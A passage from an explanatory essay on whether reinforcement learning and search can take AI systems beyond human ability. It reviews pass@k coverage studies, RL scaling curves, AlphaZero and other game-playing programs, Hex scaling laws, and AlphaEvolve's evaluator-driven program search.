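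Another reply is that the training runs were too short. Yue and colleagues stopped at 450 steps and left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), ProRL produced solution strategies that its base model did not have. But the gain from ProRL looks small on a later benchmark.

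### Problems that base models miss

If a base model already solves nearly every problem in a benchmark when it has 1,024 attempts, the benchmark can't show that training added anything. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) therefore assembled problems that base models fail. They started with 53,682 competition problems and removed those with ambiguous answer formats, because common verifiers misgrade them. One, for example, would reject "5, 3, 4" when the reference answer was "3, 4, 5". They then dropped every problem that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved within 16 attempts and took a random sample of the rest. To filter out wrong reference answers, they kept only the problems for which o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, two stronger OpenAI models, reached the reference answer within two attempts.

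This left 184 problems, and 21 smaller models each made 1,024 attempts at every one. At least one model failed on each of 181 problems, and all 11 base models failed on 41 of the problems. To test a trained model, the researchers gave it 1,024 attempts at the problems its own starting model had missed.

| Starting model | Trained model | Training | Missed before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
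| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | ProRL, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | ProRL, version 2 | Reinforcement learning, longer | 115 | 11 (10%) |
| R1-Distill 7B | Skywork-OR1 | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Imitating a stronger model | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Imitating a stronger model | 116 | 77 (66%) |

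The smallest gains could be partly luck. A model with a $p$ of one in 2,000 has a 60% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts at a problem, so a second batch from the starting model would probably solve a few of the problems it missed the first time. Skywork-OR1's 21 problems are harder to attribute to luck. Its training used a higher temperature and kept the model's output more varied, which fits the view that exploration is the bottleneck. The comparison with imitation is imperfect because the models and training set-ups differ, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out, but it does suggest that networks of this size can learn to solve many of these problems if they are shown how.

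The benchmark's problems cover ordinary high-school topics, and GPT-5 rated their difficulty for people at a median of 4 out of 10. It gave a rating of 6.5 or lower to all 41 problems that no base model solved. So these small models got stuck well below the level of a human expert, on problems that stronger reasoning models could solve in one or two attempts.

### More coverage on some tasks, less on others

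The most recent study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), explains much of the disagreement but does not fully settle it. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then measured coverage at 1,024 attempts on many tasks. The most common result was the one Yue and colleagues had reported, higher scores with one attempt and lower coverage, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that Qwen rarely solved at first, Qwen's score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. On AIME 2025, coverage moved in opposite directions for the two models. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the change on a programming benchmark.

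The team also compared the methods the Qwen model used before and after training, using 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. A language model sorted the answers by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to that question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a much faster binary search.

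This doesn't prove that the methods are new, because a method the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from a sample of 16 answers 44% of the time. A larger sample from the base model would help show how many of these methods it really lacked.

Cheng and colleagues then show mathematically that coverage can rise or fall without any new methods. In their model, the policy picks a method from a fixed list and then carries it out. Training on one set of problems favours the methods that work there. On a new problem, the policy picks among the favoured methods in the same proportions as the base model and never picks the others. Suppose only one method works on the new problem, and the base model picks it 1% of the time. Its share rises to 10% if training favoured it and another method that the base model picks 9% of the time, but falls to zero if training favoured only other methods.

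The effect on pass@k is largest for problems where $p$ is around $1/k$. If training raises $p$ from one in 10,000 to one in 500, the chance of a success in 1,024 attempts goes from 10% to 87%. The model could already produce the solution before training, though on a benchmark the gain looks like a new ability. The theory assumes a fixed list of methods, so it can't rule out that training creates new ones, but it does show that pass@k alone isn't enough to tell whether it has.

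Timbers's argument may not depend much on whether training creates a new method or makes a very rare one common. If no expert has found a solution that a base model would produce once in 10,000 attempts, training the model to produce it half the time takes it past the experts. His premise holds only if the base model's odds are high enough for some attempts to succeed during training. None of these studies measured whether they are for problems beyond expert level.

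### Training curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues looked at the question from the other side and measured where reinforcement learning stops improving a model. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They held back 1,000 problems from the set of 53,000 mathematics problems they trained on. As training went on, they measured the pass rate $R$ on the held-back problems and fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

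$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used so far, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the level that the curve approaches but never reaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ controls how steep the curve is. With $B = 2$, a run has made 90% of its gain by three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% by ten times, so most of the computation in a long run would raise the pass rate very little.

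Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. For their best recipe, ScaleRL, $A$ was 0.61. By this fit, further training with that recipe would never get the model above 61% on problems of this kind.

$A$ changed with the training recipe, so it is not a fixed ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02. Other update formulas, larger batches, and excluding from the update any group whose attempts all scored the same also raised $A$. Increasing the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised it too, but slowed early progress. Once the best choices were combined, reversing any single one made little difference to $A$ and mostly affected speed. A much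 larger model had a much higher $A$ and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation.

So the fitted maximum, $A$, depends on the recipe, model and problem set. Khatri and colleagues say the formula is valid only for a fixed model and fixed training data. A harder set of problems would give the same model a lower $A$. The researchers had no human score to compare $A$ with. Changing how numbers were rounded in the last layer moved $A$ by nine points, which would be strange if $A$ were a limit on human ability.

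The fits can't show that reinforcement learning as a method has a maximum either, because an S-shaped curve always levels off somewhere. Cheng and colleagues fitted both this curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computation to their own training runs. Up to step 200, the two were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice the computation. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. The straight line has to fail eventually because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but these runs don't show whether it would fail because the model had stopped improving or because it was already solving every problem.

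If human ability does set a limit, it will most likely be because the training problems run out. Once a model gets nearly all of its exam and competition problems right, its groups of attempts contain only successes and training stops. When that happens depends on how hard a problem people could write and answer. The model might still do better than its teachers on problems outside the training set, but the reward would no longer train it to do so. A recipe that relies entirely on exam questions probably has this limit, but a verifiable reward doesn't have to, because a proof checker or a timer on a computer program can score attempts at problems that nobody has solved.

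## How search passed the best human players in games

The rules of chess determine the winner of any game, so, like a proof checker, they can score play that nobody has tried before. Older programs used this by combining human chess knowledge with deep look-ahead, and newer ones by learning from games against themselves.

### Look-ahead in classical chess programs

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the design of classical chess programs to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. In this design, a search function plays out possible continuations in the computer's memory, and an evaluation function scores each position the search reaches.

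The evaluation function contains human knowledge of the game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the one in Stockfish, the program that won the 2016 computer championship. Its developers listed features of a position, such as the pieces on each side, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, and gave each feature $\phi_i$ a weight $w_i$. The value of a position $s$ is the weighted sum

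$$v(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. Depending on the reply, the evaluation gives White +3 or −1 pawns after A, and +1 or +2 after B. Black will choose whichever reply is worse for White, so A is worth −1 and B is worth +1, and White should play B. This rule is called minimax. To look further ahead, the program evaluates the last positions in the tree and works backwards, taking the highest value on White's turns and the lowest on Black's.

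A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are 30⁴ = 810,000 ways to play the next four moves, counting both sides, and about 656 billion ways to play the next eight. Alpha-beta pruning skips most of them without changing the result. If the program has already scored White's move B at +1 and then finds a reply that makes move A worth −1, it can drop A, because Black's other replies can't make A any better for White. If it always examined the best moves first, it could look eight moves ahead by evaluating about 1.6 million positions instead of 656 billion. The best moves aren't known in advance, but the program gets a good ordering from a shallower search and from rules of thumb about captures.

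A grandmaster judges a position much better than a weighted sum of features does, but look-ahead makes up for the difference. Suppose White can sacrifice the queen to force checkmate three moves later. Right after the sacrifice, the evaluation puts White about nine pawns down. A deep enough search reaches the checkmate, where the rules give the result and no judgement is needed. So a program can find moves that its developers would have missed, even though they chose every feature in its evaluation. Deep Blue used this design to beat Kasparov in 1997.

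The design failed in Go, where a player can have more than 300 legal moves and nobody could write a good evaluation function. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, samples possible continuations, returns more often to moves that have done well, and averages the results. This made Go programs much stronger, but Plaat recalls that they stayed around strong amateur level for years. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined the method with neural networks first trained on human games, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

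### The AlphaZero loop

The full account of AlphaZero appeared in *Science* in December 2018. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, describe a single neural network with parameters $\theta$. Given a position $s$, it computes

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $p$ is the policy, a probability for each legal move, and $v$ is an estimate of the final result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training starts with random parameters and repeats these steps:

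1. From the current position, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows promising moves until it reaches a position that is new to the search, and the network evaluates that position. If the game is over there, the rules supply the result instead.
2. The program counts how often the simulations chose each move in the current position. These shares form a new set of probabilities, $\pi$, and the program picks its move according to them.
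3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. For positions from these games, training adjusts the network so that $p$ moves closer to $\pi$ and $v$ moves closer to $z$.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

Search improves on the network's first proposal by checking it. In a simplified form of the rule that AlphaZero inherited from AlphaGo Zero, a simulation chooses the move $a$ with the highest value of

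$$Q(a) + k\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average value of the positions found after $a$ so far, $N(a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried $a$, $N$ is the total for all moves, and $k$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%. After 100 simulations, 80 have tried A, with an average value of 0.10, and 20 have tried B, with an average of 0.05. With $k = 1$, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.15, so the next simulation tries A again. If further simulations find a strong reply to A and its average falls to zero, its score falls to about 0.10, and the search switches to B. By the end of the 800 simulations, B may have received 600 of them, so the search has changed the network's 80% to 20%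 split in favour of A to 75% to 25% in favour of B.

Training then minimises the loss

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, this term is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. In the example, it is 1.26 before the network learns from the search and would be 0.56 if the network matched $\pi$ exactly. The last term keeps the parameters small. After the update, the network rates B highest before any search, so the next search in a similar position starts from a better proposal and can use its 800 simulations to examine other possibilities.

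This loss uses no human games. The program's own search supplies $\pi$, and the rules determine $z$. The first games consist of random moves, but some end in a win, so the network can start learning which positions tend to win. A slightly better network makes the search slightly better, which gives the network a better target. People did supply the rules, a network structure suited to a grid, a maximum game length and the typical number of legal moves, which sets how much random noise the program adds to its choices during training. The noise makes the search try moves that the network would otherwise ignore.

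AlphaZero averages the values from its search because a neural network's errors would do more damage under minimax. Suppose 30 replies are equally good and the network's estimate of each has a random error of typical size 0.1. Minimax takes the lowest estimate, which will be about 0.2 too low on average. The average of all 30 will typically be off by only about 0.02. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging is why AlphaZero's search succeeded in chess with a neural network, while earlier programs that combined neural networks with alpha-beta search had not kept up with the fastest hand-written ones.

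The loop also avoids two difficulties in training R1-Zero. R1-Zero learns nothing from a question when all 16 of its attempts fail. In self-play the opponent is always as strong as the player, so games at every skill level produce both wins and losses, and suitable problems run out only when play is close to perfect. R1-Zero also receives one score for a chain of thousands of tokens, while AlphaZero's search provides a separate target for each move.

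### Training and match results

AlphaZero's chess version trained for nine hours. About 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated the games, and 16 newer ones updated the network. Silver and colleagues reported 44 million training games in their 2017 paper, or about 1,360 per second, compared with about seven attempts per second for R1-Zero.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In shogi it took two hours to overtake Elmo, the champion program, and in Go it took 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Training took 12 hours in total for shogi and 13 days for Go.

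The fully trained program then played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, with three hours per game for each side and 15 extra seconds per move. It won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% of its games against an earlier AlphaGo Zero. It beat Stockfish even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, although it examined 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million.

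The Elo scale, which chess uses for ratings, turns such results into a difference in strength. If one player is rated $d$ points above another, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. AlphaZero scored 57.45% against Stockfish, a lead of about 50 points. Very strong chess programs draw most of their games with each other, so large differences in skill produce small differences in rating.

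AlphaZero had won an earlier match in 2017 with 28 wins and 72 draws, but that match drew criticism. Each side had a fixed minute per move, and the Chessprogramming wiki, an online reference on chess programs, mentions disputed playing conditions and a possible hardware advantage for AlphaZero. The 1,000-game match addressed some of these complaints by using tournament time limits and stronger hardware settings for Stockfish. The two programs still ran on different kinds of processor, so nobody can say exactly what equal hardware would mean. DeepMind also tested a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book, a store of prepared first moves. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), a report on Chess.com, notes that this version won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had the black pieces, though it still lost the match. AlphaZero probably lost some of those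 games because DeepMind had added slight randomness to its openings to avoid repeating the same game.

None of these opponents was a person, so the claim that AlphaZero surpassed people rests on its victories over programs that had already done so. Its style of play adds some evidence that human play didn't limit it. During training it discovered the common human chess openings by itself and played them often. In shogi it often played one of the two most popular human openings but rarely the other. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the results (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), quotes the shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu, who observed that the program moved its king to the centre of the board, against established theory, and still kept control of the game.

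### Strength with and without search

The match results don't separate the network's contribution from the search's, but a chess tournament run by Google DeepMind researchers comes close. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had every pair of programs play 400 games. They entered AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas, each with and without tree search.

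| Player | Search while playing | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | None | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | One move ahead | 1992 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2470 |
| Leela, policy network alone | None | 2292 |
| Leela, value network alone | One move ahead | 2418 |
| Leela | 400 simulations per move | 2858 |
| Student network, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 |
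| Stockfish 16, the student's teacher | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 |

Search raised AlphaZero's rating by 693 Elo points and Leela's by 566. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero with 400 simulations would score about 98% against its own policy network. Both have the same training, so the gain must come from search during play. The value networks in the table have ratings in between because a value network has to evaluate the position after each legal move before choosing one. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes this as imitating a search one move deep.

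The comparison also shows how much a better network helps. Leela's policy network, which looks at no later positions, is only 178 points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations. But the policy networks learned from search during training, so "without search" means only without search during play. The table can't show how strong they would be if they had been trained without search.

The student in the table is an attempt to put the results of search directly into a network. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move for 50 milliseconds. They then trained the student to predict the resulting 15.3 billion evaluations. During play, it predicts a value for each legal move and picks the highest. Nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so the student can't simply have memorised the answers.

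The student reached a rating of 2299, 412 points below its teacher, which means an expected score of about 9% against it. Larger students did better than smaller ones, but Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a still larger one would close the gap. Monroe and Chalmers later trained a network of similar size on self-play games and gave it a structure that suits the way chess pieces move. It reached 2385 without tree search and used less computation per move than the student, but was still more than 300 points below Stockfish.

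The student also has a rating of 2895 from fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level but isn't comparable with the other ratings in the table. Against other programs on Lichess, it rates 2299, and the tournament scale is fixed to that figure. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference of almost 600 points. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the student more chances to make a mistake. People and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so the two sets of ratings may have drifted apart. Programs may also punish the student's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In games where the student's top five moves all looked at least 99% winning, it used Stockfish to finish.

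The student earned its 2895 rating against people. Treating that as a tournament rating would wrongly rank the student above its teacher and above Leela with search. The result matters because it shows that a network can play at grandmaster level with almost no search during a game, although producing its training data took a very large amount of search.

Better judgement can be more useful than more search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a tournament game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break through. Their network gave a 93% probability to the only move that saved the game and correctly judged the position a likely draw. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as an easy win for itself, and it kept misjudging it for more than 100 moves. A fortress holds for longer than any practical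 search can look ahead, so searching more positions doesn't help unless the evaluation recognises the fortress.

### Training, search and perfect play in Hex

Unlike chess, the board game Hex has a known perfect player on small boards, so researchers can measure how close a program comes to perfect play. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions of them at different points in training. He had the versions play each other and measured the best ones against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. He set perfect play at an Elo of zero, so weaker players have negative ratings.

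On every board, the best performance for a given amount of training computation stayed near random play at first, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computation until it levelled off at perfect play. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. On the 9×9 board, the fastest network reached perfect play in a little under three hours on one graphics card.

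This is the second cause of a flat curve in the table of plateaus, the task's own maximum. Jones's experiment had no human players, so his curves don't show how well people would do. But a barrier at human level should bend the curve somewhere below perfect play, and Jones saw no such bend on any board.

Jones also expresses the slope as a win rate. A player with twice as much training computation as its opponent wins about two thirds of the time. A simple model gives the same ratio. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. Jones suggests that training might work in a similar way, with each player picking the best from a pool of strategies as large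 as its computation. He adds that, on his evidence alone, the match could be a coincidence.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, checked the idea on other games. They write the expected score of player $i$ against player $j$ as

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + (C_j/C_i)^{\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is each player's training computation. The random-number model requires $\alpha = 1$, or 400 Elo points per tenfold increase. Jones's results correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 1.3, with which twice the computation would win about 71% of games. For Connect Four and Pentago, Neumann and Gros found 0.55, which gives only 59%. Two thirds is therefore not a general law. The shape of the curve was the same, though. In both games, the best ratings rose in a straight line against the logarithm of computation right up to the level of optimal play.

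Smooth improvement isn't guaranteed either. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that larger networks trained on draughts and on Oware, an African board game, eventually played worse than smaller ones. Oware networks with different training settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play didn't cause the decline. Neumann and Gros link it to late positions that recur in many games. The larger networks seem to have learned these well at the expense of the opening, where good judgement matters more. Someone who saw only the decline could easily have mistaken it for the limit of self-play.

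Jones also varied the amount of search during play. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search with no loss of strength. With a hundred times as much training, a player that had needed to examine 225 positions per move could therefore play equally well by examining about one. For any single network, more search helped up to a point and then added little strength.

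Jones was surprised that computation could be traded so evenly between search and training, because searching for one move uses far less of it than training a network. His explanation is that search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. The better choice may therefore depend on how many questions a system will answer, with search favored for a few and training for millions. The ratio comes from a single small game, and there's no strong reason to expect the same one for language models.

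### StarCraft II and Dota 2

AlphaZero used search both in training and during play. The video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 show what self-play can do without tree search at either stage. Developers could run many games in parallel and faster than real time, and each game had a clear winner. But tree search was very hard to apply. Players can't see their opponents' actions across much of the map, so the program doesn't know the exact position to search from. StarCraft II also offers about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game of Dota 2 can involve 20,000 decisions, compared with about 80 moves in chess.

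DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to play StarCraft II by imitating human games, then improved by playing against many versions of itself. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's races, and DeepMind reported that it ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. On a server with 100,000 ranked players, the remaining 0.2% would be about 200 people. An earlier version had beaten two professionals 5–0 each, then lost a live game to one of them when it had to move a camera around the map as people do. AlphaStar clearly played at a professional level, but these results don't establish that it was better than the best players.

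OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, started from random play and trained for ten months, playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games. An earlier version lost two games to professional teams in August 2018. In April 2019 the final version beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against members of the public. Both sides could choose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and OpenAI removed some of its mechanics. The program also controlled all five characters on its team with perfect coordination, which may account for some of its success.

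OpenAI Five is therefore good evidence that a machine can beat champions without tree search. It searched by playing a huge number of complete games during training, with the policy shifting towards whatever had worked. R1-Zero learns in much the same way, so DeepSeek's failure to train R1 with tree search is not in itself a reason to expect a limit at human level.

Programs are far ahead of people in chess and Go but not in StarCraft II. The evidence doesn't show whether tree search explains this difference, because the games differ in too many other ways. StarCraft II has hidden information and long games, which make learning harder, and DeepMind limited how quickly AlphaStar could act to make the contest fairer. Nobody has tested the same StarCraft II network with and without tree search, which is the comparison the chess table gives for chess.

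### Exact rules, fast simulation and an undisputed result

Chess and Go suit AlphaZero because of three properties, each of which supports a different part of the loop.

The rules are exact, so a forced checkmate found in simulation also works in the real game. DeepMind's later program MuZero relied less on exact rules. It searched with a model of the game that it had learned itself, and still matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go. But its training games were played under the real rules, so training could correct the model's wrong predictions.

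Fast simulation makes self-play practical. If AlphaZero's 44 million training games had each taken an hour and run one after another, they would have lasted about 5,000 years. The search also adds hundreds of simulated positions to every move. A program could learn the same things from slower games, but training would take too long.

Nobody disputes the result of a game either. A win counts even if every expert thought the moves were absurd, so a program can learn to put its king in the middle of a shogi board. If a panel of masters had scored the games for quality instead, the network would have learned to predict the panel's opinion, and the search would have looked for moves the panel liked. The panel might have deducted points for a king in the centre before the program could show that it worked.

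## When an attempt is cheap and when it is not

A computer can simulate a game of chess quickly, exactly and with little compute. Some other tasks, such as writing a proof, come close to this, while testing a new virus in a laboratory does not, and many tasks lie in between.

### Price, duration and fidelity

Buckman's condition that attempts be easy to simulate combines three quantities: the money or computation an attempt uses, its duration from start to score, and its fidelity, meaning how well the score predicts the result people care about.

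Price limits how many attempts a searcher can make, and duration limits how many can follow one another, with earlier results guiding later ones. A budget $M$ buys $M/c$ attempts at a price of $c$ each. In a time $T$, at most $T/d$ attempts of duration $d$ can run in sequence. Suppose the budget is $100,000 and the time is a year. If each attempt costs $10 and takes a week, the searcher can make 10,000 attempts but only in 52 successive rounds. If each costs $1,000 and takes an hour, the budget covers only 100 attempts, and there is time to run them all in sequence so that each can build on the one before.

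Attempts at mathematics problems are cheap. R1-Zero's training used about 70 seconds of processor time per attempt, or about 4 cents at $2 per processor-hour.

Other attempts take far more computation or money. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeated trial, with tests that take from seconds to about 100 hours of computation. The longest training run by Khatri and colleagues took about 100,000 GPU-hours. In laboratory work, making the genome of a small virus costs roughly $3,000, according to the website Live in the Future.

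| Attempt | Reported price or duration | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a mathematical object with a program | Seconds on one device | Nothing, if the program is correct |
| A large computation, such as training a small model | About 100 compute-hours | Whether larger models behave the same way |
| A long training run for a reasoning model | About 100,000 GPU-hours | Whether the recipe suits other models and data |
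| A robot arm loading a dishwasher | Several minutes | Whether the arm can cope with other kitchens |
| Making a small virus genome | About $3,000 | Whether the virus works, which takes further tests |

At $2 per hour, one kind of training experiment would cost about $200 and the other about $200,000. AI research therefore includes some of the cheapest attempts and some of the most expensive.

### Barnett's pure reasoning tasks

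Matthew Barnett wrote the Epoch AI essay that compares writing proofs with loading a dishwasher. He argues that reasoning models will become superhuman mainly at what he calls pure reasoning tasks, which meet two criteria:

1. The text used in pretraining contains a lot of information that helps with the task.
2. A program can check solutions cheaply, for example by running tests. Barnett also allows a language model as the checker if it judges quality reliably.

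Buckman's answer includes nothing like the first criterion, but that criterion matters because relevant knowledge raises $p$, the chance that one attempt succeeds. If $p$ is one in a million, a success costs about $40,000 at 4 cents per attempt and $3 billion at $3,000 per attempt. If $p$ is one in 20, a success costs 80 cents at the lower price and $60,000 at the higher one. A model that already has a lot of relevant knowledge can therefore learn from attempts that would be much too expensive for a beginner.

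Proofs and programming puzzles meet both criteria, and Barnett gave a 60% chance that an AI would beat the top mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027. He also includes some work without a formal test, such as a 1975 paper by the philosopher Paul Grice, whose argument is neither strictly formal nor provably correct but is widely regarded as strong. He therefore finds large improvements plausible in legal writing, theoretical science and financial modelling.

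The robot arm fails the second criterion because its slow attempts yield very little feedback. Video editing takes place entirely on a computer, yet Barnett thinks it fails both criteria. Instructions for the software are easy to find online, but the skill of getting each cut and movement right is arguably not written down anywhere. Feedback on an edit is also hard to get and infrequent. He suspects that most economically valuable work resembles video editing more than mathematics.

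His two examples of judgement are hard to distinguish, though. People recognise a good edit just as they recognise a good argument. If a language model could learn to grade philosophy, it might also learn to grade edits, and companies could pay editors to record their work as training data. The criteria probably describe what is expensive at a given time better than a permanent division between tasks.

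Barnett also predicted that agents able to operate ordinary software reliably would arrive significantly later than good reasoning models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that 950 of its agents had worked for 21 hours on databases of genes, so agents can do some computer work for long stretches. But Barnett's claim was about full substitutes for office workers, and operating office software through menus and windows is different from searching a database. A better test would give agents and people the same week of office work and count how often someone had to step in.

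### What AlphaEvolve varied and what scored it

AlphaEvolve works on problems where an attempt is a computer program and another program can score it. The process runs as follows:

1. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores.
2. The system picks an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt, together with other programs and their scores.
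3. A language model proposes a change to the code. The system uses a fast version of Google's Gemini for many quick proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
4. The evaluation function runs the changed program, and the system stores the result for later rounds.

The language models' parameters stay the same, so the search happens while the models are answering. It can still find new things because each round starts from programs that did well in earlier ones. The results were clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time.

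Their best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that takes up much of the computation in neural networks. The school method for multiplying two 2×2 grids needs eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven. A 4×4 grid is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For the next 56 years, nobody found a method for ordinary numbers that needed fewer and could be nested in the same way within larger grids.

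AlphaEvolve varied a program that searches for such methods, beginning with a standard optimisation routine. The evaluation function ran each version from several random starting points and scored it on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it did so. After 15 changes to the code, the program found a method with 48 multiplications for grids of complex numbers. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, with the method nested five levels deep, it needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

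The system improved on the best known method for 14 grid sizes in all. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one, beating the record of 592.

These results support Timbers's claim that a verifiable reward has no human ceiling, since nobody had published anything as good. But some of the gains are tiny, such as a bound that moved from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In matrix multiplication, some of the results AlphaEvolve beat came from researchers who had also used computer search.

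Google also used AlphaEvolve to write a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. Trying every proposed rule on live machines would have been slow and risky, so Google tested them in a simulator that replayed past workloads. The winning rule also did well on recent workloads that the search hadn't used. After Google introduced it everywhere, measurements confirmed the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The simulator was accurate partly because the rule could only rank machines that the existing scheduler had already found suitable. This restriction also meant that a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it.

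For another task, AlphaEvolve's evaluation function timed code on the real processors. The system sped up an important part of Gemini's training code by 23% on average, which cut total training time by 1%. The work took days, compared with several months for engineers.

### Costs that the price of an attempt leaves out

A search can use evaluations that take hours if it needs few of them. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of proposals from small language models, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, so it can use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate each one. Novikov and colleagues attribute the reduction to several changes, including stronger language models and more information in the prompts.

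The system can also run easy tests first and drop programs that fail them. Suppose the easy tests take one unit of compute per program, a full evaluation takes 100, and one program in ten passes the easy tests. Evaluating 1,000 programs then takes 11,000 units instead of 100,000. However, the easy tests may reject a program that would have scored highest in the full evaluation.

Someone also has to write the evaluation function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts worked with AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions. If that takes six months, even a test that runs in one second can't be used until the six months are over. This experience fits Gwern Branwen's point in Barber's survey that the effort of setting up a verifier for each domain matters most.

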